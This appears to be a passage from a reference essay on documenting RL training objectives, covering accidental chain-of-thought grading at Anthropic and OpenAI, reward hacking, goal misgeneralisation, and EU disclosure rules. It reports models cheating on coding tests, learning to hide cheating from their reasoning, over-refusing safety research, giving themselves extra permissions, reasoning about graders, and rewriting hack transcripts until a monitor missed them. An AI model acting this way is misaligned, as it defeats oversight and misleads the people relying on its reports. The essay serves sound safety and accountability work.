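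In a hypothetical coding task, two attempts produce the same program, which cheats on a test. The model's reasoning mentions the cheating in only one of them. A grader that receives only the program gives both attempts 0.8. A grader that also receives the reasoning gives the candid attempt 0.4 and the silent one 0.8. The average is now 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the silent attempt and away from the candid one. Because both attempts cheat, the model learns only not to mention the cheating. The published instructions could be identical for both graders, since only their input differs.

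How much harm the error did is disputed. One commenter on a repost of a critical post about the error argued that it could not have had any effect, because the reward for such tasks depends on whether the model completed them and not on what it thought. Others replied that a grader might well mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if its job was to judge the result. Anthropic partly supports them by acknowledging that preference models, a kind of reward model, received the reasoning in some cases. It says the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but it does not know whether the effect was significant.

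Among later models, the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8, according to the same discussion. Despite the drop, the models did not differ significantly in how often they could complete a secret task unnoticed, or in tests of how informative their reasoning was. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the two models differ in other ways and later models partly learn from the transcripts of earlier ones.

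The post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is mainly about how the error could last so long. Redwood treats the February and April disclosures as two independent incidents and thinks the first should have led Anthropic to change its procedures. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error with a few hours of work and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also praises the company for reporting the errors and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning.

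In an April update, Anthropic said that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk for a model this capable, but conceded that they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

OpenAI later reported a similar error. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built an automatic detector for such exposure, ran it on past training runs and found that AI graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories in at least part of training.

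Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error, if the inspector knew what to look for. A random sample of n episodes has a 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ chance of including at least one affected episode, where s is the share of all episodes affected.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
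|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Smaller error in Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01% | Below 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Reading episodes at random is very unlikely to catch the smallest error. Redwood's other proposal, changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes, is better suited to it. A program can run this test on every environment before training starts. Publishing a list of each grader's inputs and the test result would tell readers more about the risk than publishing the full grading instructions. It would also require the developer to run the test, which is more useful than the disclosure itself.

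### Environments that pay for the wrong behaviour

Code can also work as intended and still reward the wrong thing. This also happened in the 2019 OpenAI project, in a part of the work that had no bug. Raters compared summaries of news articles and Reddit posts under instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for the Reddit posts and 98% of the time for the news articles.

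Raters preferred the model's copied summaries to those written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests that raters who mainly checked for copying could work faster. A careful reader of the instructions might have noticed that they did not forbid copying, but could not have learned from them how raters would save time. A sample of rated pairs would have revealed more.

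In coding environments, tests replace raters, and the fault lies in a particular task whose tests a program can pass without doing the work. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for such loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems this way while preparing to train Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not measured how many problems the checks miss, but it knows they missed some because the model trained on them and behaved badly.

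A second check runs during training, when a monitor looks through the episodes for signs of reward hacking. Anthropic tested a key component of this monitor on a set of realistic hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough to have counted as a severe issue in a real run. Among the hacks it did not reliably detect were:

- doing only the part of a task that the grader would score, or looking for tasks that offered free points
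- stating a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it

These gaps are awkward because the resulting episodes look much like ordinary work. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. After one attempt at each transcript, the monitor still scored all of them above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had access to the monitor's reasoning and could make up to 50 attempts, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against the monitor.

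The developer in this case had the code, the environments and every transcript, and still missed faults. An outsider with only a written description of the objective would find far fewer faults than the developer did. Even reviewers with privileged access depend on what the developer tells them. METR, an independent evaluator, had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 and asked more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions that METR learned in private correspondence that a scan for environments that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people look over the unscanned environments, which largely reassured METR.

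Models still exploit such loopholes when they find them. *Section 4a*, from a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that have no honest solution, and on 20.0% when instructed not to. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates come from tests built to tempt the model, so they are weak evidence of how often it cheats in normal use. Another page of the notes, *Reward Hacking*, describes two methods that Anthropic had not seen before. When asked to speed up a training program, the model moved the computation to a function outside the timed section. When asked to forecast a series, it found the grader's test data and trained on that. A written objective such as "make the program faster" or "forecast accurately" would not alert readers to either method.

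The damage may spread beyond coding. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic trained models in production coding environments that it knew were exploitable. Models that learned to cheat there also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this context, so that it does not learn to associate success with breaking rules. Anthropic used this as a backup in training Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It has limited confidence that this holds for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in the study.

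A faulty environment also matters to people who use the model for other tasks. To judge the risk, they would need to know how many environments the developer checked, what share were exploitable, and which kinds of hack its monitor misses. Unusually, Anthropic published an answer to the last question, and did so after training.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that differs from the rewarded one, uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the training levels. When they moved the coin in new levels, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

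The reward and the code were both correct, but as with the car whose training routes all ran east, neither favoured one goal over the other. If the designers had put the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels, an agent that always missed it in those levels would have lost 2% of the available reward, and training would have somewhat favoured the right goal.

A reader with a description of the levels could have asked for a test with the coin moved, and the result would have been far more useful than the description.

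Language models train on so many tasks that nobody can list everything that correlates with reward. Anthropic uses the term "proxy misalignment" for bad behaviour that a model picks up from unbalanced data in which each example looks harmless. In a recent case it reports, its models had begun to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. Investigators traced this to an imbalance between sets of training data on safe behaviour, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They confirmed the cause by showing that those features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the balance without training on safety research requests. An outsider could have read every training example and found nothing wrong.

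Mythos Preview is a more serious but less clear-cut case. In early use inside Anthropic, the model sometimes took reckless steps to get around obstacles, such as giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic had not realised how much risk the model posed when this use began. Monitoring had shown loosely similar reward hacking in training, but nobody knew how that would carry over to real work. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour was mainly accidental misgeneralisation, though it allows that training may have rewarded some of it directly. The most concerning examples came from employees' complex everyday use, not from the company's test suite. Anthropic then added environments that penalise such actions.

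There are also signs that recent models attend to the grader as well as the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model does not always put its awareness of grading into words, and that this awareness increases during training and is lower in deployment. "Do the task well" and "satisfy the grader" earn the same reward wherever the grader is right, so they are as hard to tell apart as the coin and the end of the level. Reasoning about the grader doesn't prove that a model has adopted the second goal, but someone reading the grading instructions could not tell from them that the question arises.

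Reward models can generalise in unexpected ways too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs that preferred harmful answers in a single domain. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other domains, more completely than those of the underlying language model trained on the same data. The experiment used a deliberately bad training signal rather than a correct reward, but it means that a developer who found and disclosed faulty comparisons in one domain could not assume the reward was sound in the rest.

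### What incident reports added

Disclosure before training gives someone a chance to prevent a fault, while an incident report afterwards can only explain it, correct what people believed about the finished model and warn others. All the reports discussed here came too late to prevent the faults they describe.

From February to April 2026, a reader of the Opus 4.6 system card would have thought that reasoning had affected the reward in fewer than one episode in 10,000. The April update, in a document about a different model, corrected that impression by showing that a second error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anyone relying on Opus 4.6's reasoning to detect misbehaviour therefore had reason to trust it less. The February card could be honest and still badly incomplete, because a report can include only what the developer has found.

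The reports also gave critics specific evidence. Redwood used the 8% figure to argue that a small audit would probably have caught the larger error. It is less certain that the reports made later training safer. Opus 4.7, released soon after the April update, had nearly the same rate of exposure, perhaps because much of its training was already complete. The rate fell with Opus 4.8. No public evidence establishes whether Anthropic's report prompted OpenAI to scan its own past runs.

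OpenAI's report became more useful because the company sent a draft to Redwood Research before publication. Redwood's reviewers could not evaluate several key claims, so OpenAI added answers to their most important questions. OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the error had done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the affected graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood found that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the error.

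The remaining doubt is about rare behaviour. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only when it does. If 1.5% of all trajectories are affected, this happens in about one in 67,000, too rarely for either measure to detect. The run might still be large enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. Redwood puts the chance that the error suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders would need to know the scale of the training to make a better estimate, but OpenAI keeps it secret for commercial reasons. Redwood adds that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

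Before training, Anthropic had publicly committed to keeping reasoning out of the reward. This commitment contributed to the reports because it let outsiders recognise the exposure as an error. Redwood contrasts this with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning also reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent that.

A company that never searches for errors will also have none to report. OpenAI found its error because it built a tool to search for it. An empty incident record is therefore reassuring only if the developer says which checks it ran and how much of the training they covered.

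## Legal duties to disclose, trade secrets and verification

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report their errors. In the European Union, developers must by law document part of the objective, but only regulators see most of this documentation.

| Rule | What it covers about the objective | Who can read it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI, for general-purpose models | What the model is designed to optimise for | EU and national regulators, on request | Duty from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
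| EU AI Act, Annex IV, for high-risk systems | The same, plus trade-offs and later changes | Regulators | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27, for recommender systems | The main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | Everyone | February 2024 for all online platforms |

### One phrase in the AI Act

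Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document training methods, the reasons for key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). That phrase seems to allow two different answers from the designers of the undiscounted car. They could say that they optimised for quick, safe arrival, or they could give the three rewards and the discount factor, from which a regulator could work out that a crash earns more total reward than a long trip.

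Providers must have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market, which is too late to catch an error before training. They give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if the Office requests it. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which has no item on optimisation.

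According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Act does not require this documentation from providers that release a model's weights under an open-source licence, unless the model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". But weights do not show what behaviour was rewarded in training, so regulators may know less about the objective of an open model than of a closed one. The Act also generally excludes research done before a product reaches the market, so it does not require academic RL papers to disclose anything.

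Many companies follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code includes a documentation form, and Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend 400 words for the field that covers the training process and its objective. Their sample answer describes a model that first learned to predict the next word and was then trained on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. A regulator could not tell from this answer whether raters had preferred accurate answers or flattering ones. The AI Office can request further information if it needs it, but someone there would first have to notice what was missing.

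The form has a date and a version number, and providers must keep old versions for ten years after release. If a provider changed its account of the objective, the Office could compare the two versions.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also commits providers of the most advanced models to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, with redactions only for national security. The report includes an outline of the training method and a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. This makes the behaviour specification part of a regulatory filing, but the report can omit the reward.

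Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, suggests how the Office could find omissions in these specifications. If a company tests its model for flattery, it presumably intends the model not to flatter, and its specification should say so. The Office could also compare the system prompts a company files with those that outsiders have extracted from its products. Both methods compare one statement of intentions with another, and neither shows what training rewarded.

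Companies must update the Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that seriously undermines their case that the model is safe enough. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not qualify, since the chapter is about large-scale harm. If it did qualify, the company would have to log how and why the report had changed, but could leave out the new reward based on votes. Errors that expose a model's reasoning to graders are more likely to appear in the report, because the chapter lists reasoning becoming less readable as an example of relevant information.

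The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, but the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the office's first choice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received one, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

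The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not mention training objectives.

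### High-risk systems and American law

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The European Commission's *Annex IV* repeats the phrase about optimisation and adds items that would help readers interpret the answer: labelling procedures, why the performance metrics are appropriate, signed and dated test reports, and changes over the system's life. If developers revised a hospital system's reward after a bad trial, they should record the change in the file.

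The phrase is no more precise here. *General description of the AI system*, an online breakdown of Annex IV into separate items, paraphrases it as the "quality parameters" that the system is optimised for. On that reading, "accuracy" might be enough, even for a system trained on a reward with six weighted terms. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), so nobody will know for some time how regulators interpret the phrase.

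American laws on advanced models concentrate on safety plans and incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not specifically list the training objective. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws on both SB 53 and the EU Code. Congress has not passed a law that imposes similar duties.

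### What recommender systems disclose

Social media platforms have had a similar duty for longer, and they must disclose to the public. A recommender system predicts how a user will react to each post, multiplies the predictions by weights and adds up the results. Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most and why, in language that users can understand.

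As with the honest and flattering chatbot answers, the weights can decide which post ranks first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, while the chances for post B are 2% and 1%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.101 and B scores 0.030. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, a figure Twitter (now X) published in 2023, A scores 0.127 and B scores 0.290.

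Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, found that Instagram and TikTok explained their recommendations on pages linked from their terms instead of in the terms themselves. The explanations differed in detail, and Instagram's listed many of the signals it used, but neither platform let users adjust the underlying parameters.

The explanations can also be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. A regulator who checked only whether an explanation existed would have passed these explanations.

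Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues studied the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors reported that they had validated how the platform distinguishes children from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion, admitting that they could not get enough evidence about every change to the recommender system during the year. The other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. The public reports suggest that a company gets a worse result when its auditors are candid than when they are superficial, although the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

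X has gone much further than Article 27 requires by publishing a large part of its recommender code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts backwards from the user's timeline through a repository of about 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where the running system depends on something X did not release. One is the set of 30 ranking weights, which are all zero in the public code because X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers can see which reactions X predicts but not how it weights them.

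The release was still informative where people had written the rules by hand. If an author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied their score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or were in code that no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one input to a ranking model that X keeps private. Outsiders can therefore no longer tell how much paying helps. When an RL team replaces a formula with a reward model, outsiders likewise can no longer tell how much each factor counts.

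The old code can also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing parameters in code that the current system never reaches. If they had not checked which code was live, they would have reported problems in a system that X had already replaced.

Chatbots choose what to include and emphasise within a single answer, so users cannot see a ranking. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes extending this kind of transparency to hidden policies that favour certain arguments or companies in those answers, but does not claim that the Digital Services Act already requires it.

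### Objections to disclosure

Companies object to disclosure on the grounds that their training methods are trade secrets. Platforms treat ranking weights as confidential, and the law firm Sterne Kessler warns that Annex IV of the AI Act has significant implications for intellectual property. The objection is strong for graders, training environments and human comparisons, which are expensive to build and easy to copy. It is weaker for a discount factor, or for the fact that user votes count towards the reward. The AI Act requires officials who receive the documents to protect the trade secrets in them, which addresses the objection to filing the documents with a regulator but not the objection to publishing them. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot judge whether a company had a good reason to withhold something, whereas a regulator with the full file could.

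Disclosure may also help people abuse a system. If a platform publishes its exact spam threshold, spammers can stay just below it. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this danger, as do Reviglio and Fabbri. The danger is smaller for a reward used in a finished training run, since nobody can still influence that run. But a company that keeps training on thumbs-up votes could attract organised voting if it announced how much each vote counted. It could publish the overall weight and keep its methods for detecting fake votes private.

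Critics of transparency rules doubt that more paperwork changes anything. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, argued that the Act's reliance on transparency would not prevent the distortions it was meant to address. The platform audits give this doubt some support, as do the medical checklists that authors completed without improving their papers. The US law on trial results is a counterexample, at least for trials behind drug approvals. Writing the answers takes little work, at 400 words for the main field, and the Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. Checking the answers against code would take far more work, but without those checks companies would do the paperwork for little benefit.

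A company can also meet a disclosure duty with statements too vague to be informative. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, yet Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that disclosures by leading developers remained vague. Vague statements are safer for a company than precise ones because they are hard to prove false. Regulators can reduce this advantage by requesting numbers and files, since a specific claim, such as a weight of 0.2 on user votes, is either true or false.

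### Filing in confidence

A company that will not publish its objective can still file the full specification with a regulator on a fixed date, and the regulator stores it securely. The company files a new version whenever it changes the reward. Officials can then compare versions with one another, with the company's public statements and with any later incident.

A filing proves what the company claimed and when. Officials with the time and skill can also find errors in the written objective, as Knox and colleagues did with the driving rewards, but they cannot tell from the filing whether the code matched that objective. The AI Act makes false filings riskier because the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers and employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. For example, an engineer who knew that the real weight on votes was 0.4 could report a filing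 that listed it as 0.2.

The main weakness is that few people read the file. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Outside researchers, who found the known flaws in published rewards, would have no access to it.

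### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can check the file against the training run. They might be accredited specialists who visit at intervals, or residents who work on site, like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at nuclear plants. The EU's AI Act is closer to the visiting arrangement, since it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access that can extend to source code.

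A useful inspection would go through several steps:

1. The inspector picks training runs without advance notice and obtains their code, settings and logs.
2. The inspector feeds the reward code a few outputs whose correct ranking is obvious, which would reveal a reversed sign.
3. The inspector recalculates the reward for randomly chosen episodes and compares the results with the log.
4. The inspector interviews engineers about changes that the filed specification does not mention.

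The company could still present code it never used. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders likewise cannot confirm that X runs the code it released. To check, an inspector could take a saved intermediate version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the filed reward, and see whether the result resembles the next saved version. Large training runs are hard to repeat exactly, so the match would only be approximate, and a small change to the reward might escape notice.

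Resident inspectors can more easily catch changes during training, which TikTok's auditors could not reconstruct afterwards. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. Solarova and colleagues describe a related risk, that auditors may depend financially on the platforms that pay them. Either kind of inspector would still have to test the model itself to find out which goal it has learned.

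### Committing now and disclosing later

A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep a text secret and later prove what it said on an earlier date. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

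Before training, the company writes its specification s, adds a long random number k and computes

c = H(s, k)

Here H is the hash function. The company publishes c in a dated public registry and keeps s and k secret. After an agreed period, perhaps two years, it publishes both. Anyone can then recompute the hash. If the result equals c, the company has not altered the specification since the registry date.

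The random number k prevents guessing. Suppose competitors know everything in the specification except the weight on user votes, which is a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Without k, they could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matches. If k has 128 random bits, they would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of k for each version. A company can also commit to each component separately, so that after an incident it could reveal the weight on votes without revealing its grader's instructions.

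This would give RL something like the dated registration of a clinical trial, while protecting a secret when it is most valuable. But a company could register 20 specifications and later open only the one that looked best. The registry would therefore have to link each commitment to a particular training run and require the company to open all of them, with a penalty for refusing. Outsiders also can't use a commitment to find a bad objective until the company opens it.

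The hash is also not evidence that the company trained on the specification it registered. An inspector could provide that evidence by reading the specification in confidence when the run begins, checking it against the reward code, and signing a statement that includes c. When the company opened the commitment two years later, the public could read the objective and know that an outsider had compared it with the code.

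## What a specification report for RL and RLHF should require

The NeurIPS checklist, the Reward Reports template and the EU AI Act each cover only part of an objective specification, whereas the standard proposed here would require all of it. The proposal is this reference's own assessment, and no organisation has adopted it. Researchers and developers would write a *specification report*, a dated document that accompanies a paper or a released model. The first eight items in the report are for all RL projects, though small simulation studies could leave out the dated entry and the known exploits. The last three are for projects whose reward comes from people, graders or reward models.

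| Item | What the authors write | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | The result they want, in plain words, and whose interests it serves | An objective that suits the developer but not the people affected |
| Task specification | Reward function, discount factor, termination conditions, time step, starting states and environment | A ranking that flips on an unstated detail |
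| Dated entry | The specification and the measure of success, lodged before the main training run | A measure chosen after the results came in |
| Shaping reward | Every term that guides learning, kept apart from terms that measure the outcome | A bonus the learner can collect without doing the task |
| Reward log | Every reward tried, changed or dropped, with the date and reason | A change that reversed a ranking, or a reward tuned to one algorithm |
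| Two measures | The return, beside a measure that training did not use | A high score for bad behaviour |
| Preference-order check | Pairs of behaviours, the one people prefer, and the return of each | A crash that ranks above a parked car |
| Known exploits | How the authors looked for reward hacking and what they found | Loopholes that the authors know about and readers do not |
| Signals and weights | Each source of reward, its range and its weight, plus the drift penalty and stopping rule | A minor signal that outweighs the main one |
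| Rater and grader instructions | The full text, the grader's exact version and what it receives as input | A reward for evasion, flattery or length |
| Code tests | Results of tests that the code rewards what the document describes | A reversed sign, or a grader that reads what it should not |

### What carries over from clinical trials

Six of these items have a counterpart in CONSORT 2025.

| CONSORT 2025 | Specification report | Where the two differ |
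|---|---|---|
| Item 14, outcomes defined in four parts | Task specification | An outcome only measures a treatment, while a reward shapes the policy |
| Item 2, registration | Dated entry | An RL team will already have run many small experiments |
| Item 10, changes with reasons | Reward log | Changes are routine and often improve the policy |
| Items 15 and 27, how researchers assessed harms and all the harms they found | Known exploits | Nobody can read millions of episodes, so authors can only report what a search found |
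| Item 24a, the treatment as patients actually received it | Code tests | A program can do much of the checking |
| Item 8, the part that patients and the public played | Intended outcome | Few RL projects have an obvious equivalent of a patient group |

The biggest difference is that trial researchers choose a primary outcome they expect to keep, whereas RL researchers expect their first reward to be wrong and to need changing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how language models now often propose and revise rewards. In one run of the Eureka method, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. Eureka then had the model revise the best one.

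If a standard forbade such changes, researchers would be stuck with the first reward they wrote. The dated entry should therefore fix the measure of success but let researchers change the reward freely until the main run, the training run whose result the paper reports or the company releases. Later changes to either would need a reason, as they do under CONSORT.

A fixed measure can still be a bad one. *A Bird's-Eye View* reports that two of its researchers watched videos of policies trained on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much, so the problem lies in the benchmark's reward and not only in odd solutions RL happened to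 find.

Authors should combine human judgment of videos with direct measurements of whatever could cause harm, because some harms, such as excessive force, are hard to see on video. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Raters' judgments of whether a policy had done its task agreed well with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the care tasks (0.36). Only two people rated the videos, but non-experts can spot some failures, such as a robot rocking in place instead of walking.

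### Evidence for the general items

The case for preference-order checks is strong because people are bad at judging a reward function from its formula. In the first study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners who saw two reward functions and nothing else picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. The expert ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's true measure of success, so a real expert's mistakes would lower the 93% figure.

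The check can be short. In the same small grid world, scores from ranking 12 behaviours correlated highly with scores from ranking 1,200. Twelve behaviours make 66 pairs, which is enough for most papers if the behaviours differ in kind. Someone outside the design team should do the ranking. For every term in the reward, the set should include a behaviour that earns reward from that term without achieving the intended outcome, because a designer who has just added a term is unlikely to think of one unprompted. One automated method, CARD, already runs a simple version of this check before training by testing whether a candidate reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

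Separating the shaping reward from the true reward lets readers tell which rewards define the task and which only guide learning. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely, none separated the two, and only three reported the return. They recommend reporting the return with and without shaping. If the shaped return rises during training while the true return falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task.

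One reason to log dropped rewards is that they may work better than the ones researchers keep. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues tried a reward that later scored 138,092 on average with a standard algorithm, then submitted a different one that scored 1,031. A log of both would let a reader rerun the first. About half of the participants named a specific error before changing a reward, and a column for reasons would let readers tell such changes from guesses. But no study has tested whether readers with a log find more faults than readers without one.

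Evidence for requiring a statement of intended outcome is weaker still. Knox and colleagues list people with an interest in how a car drives, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents, and note that their interests carry different weight in different places. Nobody has measured whether naming these people leads to better rewards. The statement is still worth including because it takes only a few sentences and because no one can rank pairs of behaviours without knowing whose preferences count.

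CONSORT distinguishes harms that researchers looked for systematically from harms they happened to notice, and the same distinction is useful for known exploits. "None found" is much stronger evidence if a monitor scanned every episode and researchers tested how many planted exploits it catches.

### Extra items for learned and graded rewards

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one update. Developers should report on the combined update, because a report on each change alone would probably have missed the problem with GPT-4o in April 2025.

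Some developers already publish much of this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, names the reward model, the source of the prompts and the penalty on long answers. It plots reward and average answer length during training and states that the released version comes from iteration 29. It also reports three negative findings, including that training on unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding. The team also tracked reward on a separate set of prompts, which can show whether the gains carry over to new questions. But if the same reward model does the scoring, this check can't show whether the reward model is right.

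*Contextual Candour* (2026) is a good example of brief and useful reporting on an AI grader. It states that GPT-4.1-Nano judged outputs during training, with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0. The researchers also saved 360 outputs from the beginning, middle and end of training and graded each ten times to see how much the reward varied. Authors should report this variation, though a consistent grader can still be wrong, for example if it always prefers flattery.

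Repeat gradings also make the code test that alters only the model's reasoning more reliable. If altering the reasoning changes the reward by more than regrading does, the grader probably has access to the reasoning. For example, if repeat scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.042, and the average difference over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.0042. A real shift of 0.02 would be nearly five standard errors, which is easy to detect.

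As basic checks, developers should also score outputs whose correct ranking is obvious and recalculate the rewards of randomly chosen episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests auditing the most influential parts of training, such as the end, more heavily.

OpenAI had a policy of keeping reasoning away from graders when it accidentally exposed reasoning to them, so such a policy cannot replace these tests. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI keeps the policy and says it is working on better internal processes to prevent a repeat.

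### A report on a support assistant

Suppose a software company trains an assistant to handle customers' support tickets. A reward model gives each conversation a preference score from 0 to 1, and the company adds a bonus if the ticket closes:

r = 0.7 × preference score + 0.2 × closed

Here "closed" is 1 if the ticket closes and 0 if it stays open. Some problems have no solution. If the assistant honestly answers "cannot be fixed", the preference score is 0.6 and the ticket stays open, so the reward is 0.42. If it falsely answers "fixed", the preference score is only 0.5, but the customer closes the ticket and the reward is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55. The company's report might contain these entries:

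| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Customers get a working product or learn quickly that no fix exists. The company also wants fewer open tickets. |
| Task specification | An episode is one ticket and ends when it closes or after 20 messages. The reward comes once, at the end, without discounting. |
| Shaping reward | The bonus for closing, which stands in for "problem solved" |
| Two measures | Average reward: 0.51 under version 1, 0.60 under version 2. Tickets handled correctly, in a staff check of 200: 71%, then 58%. |
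| Preference-order check | Version 2 ranks a false "fixed" above an honest "cannot be fixed" |
| Code tests | The recalculated reward matched the log for all 300 tickets sampled |

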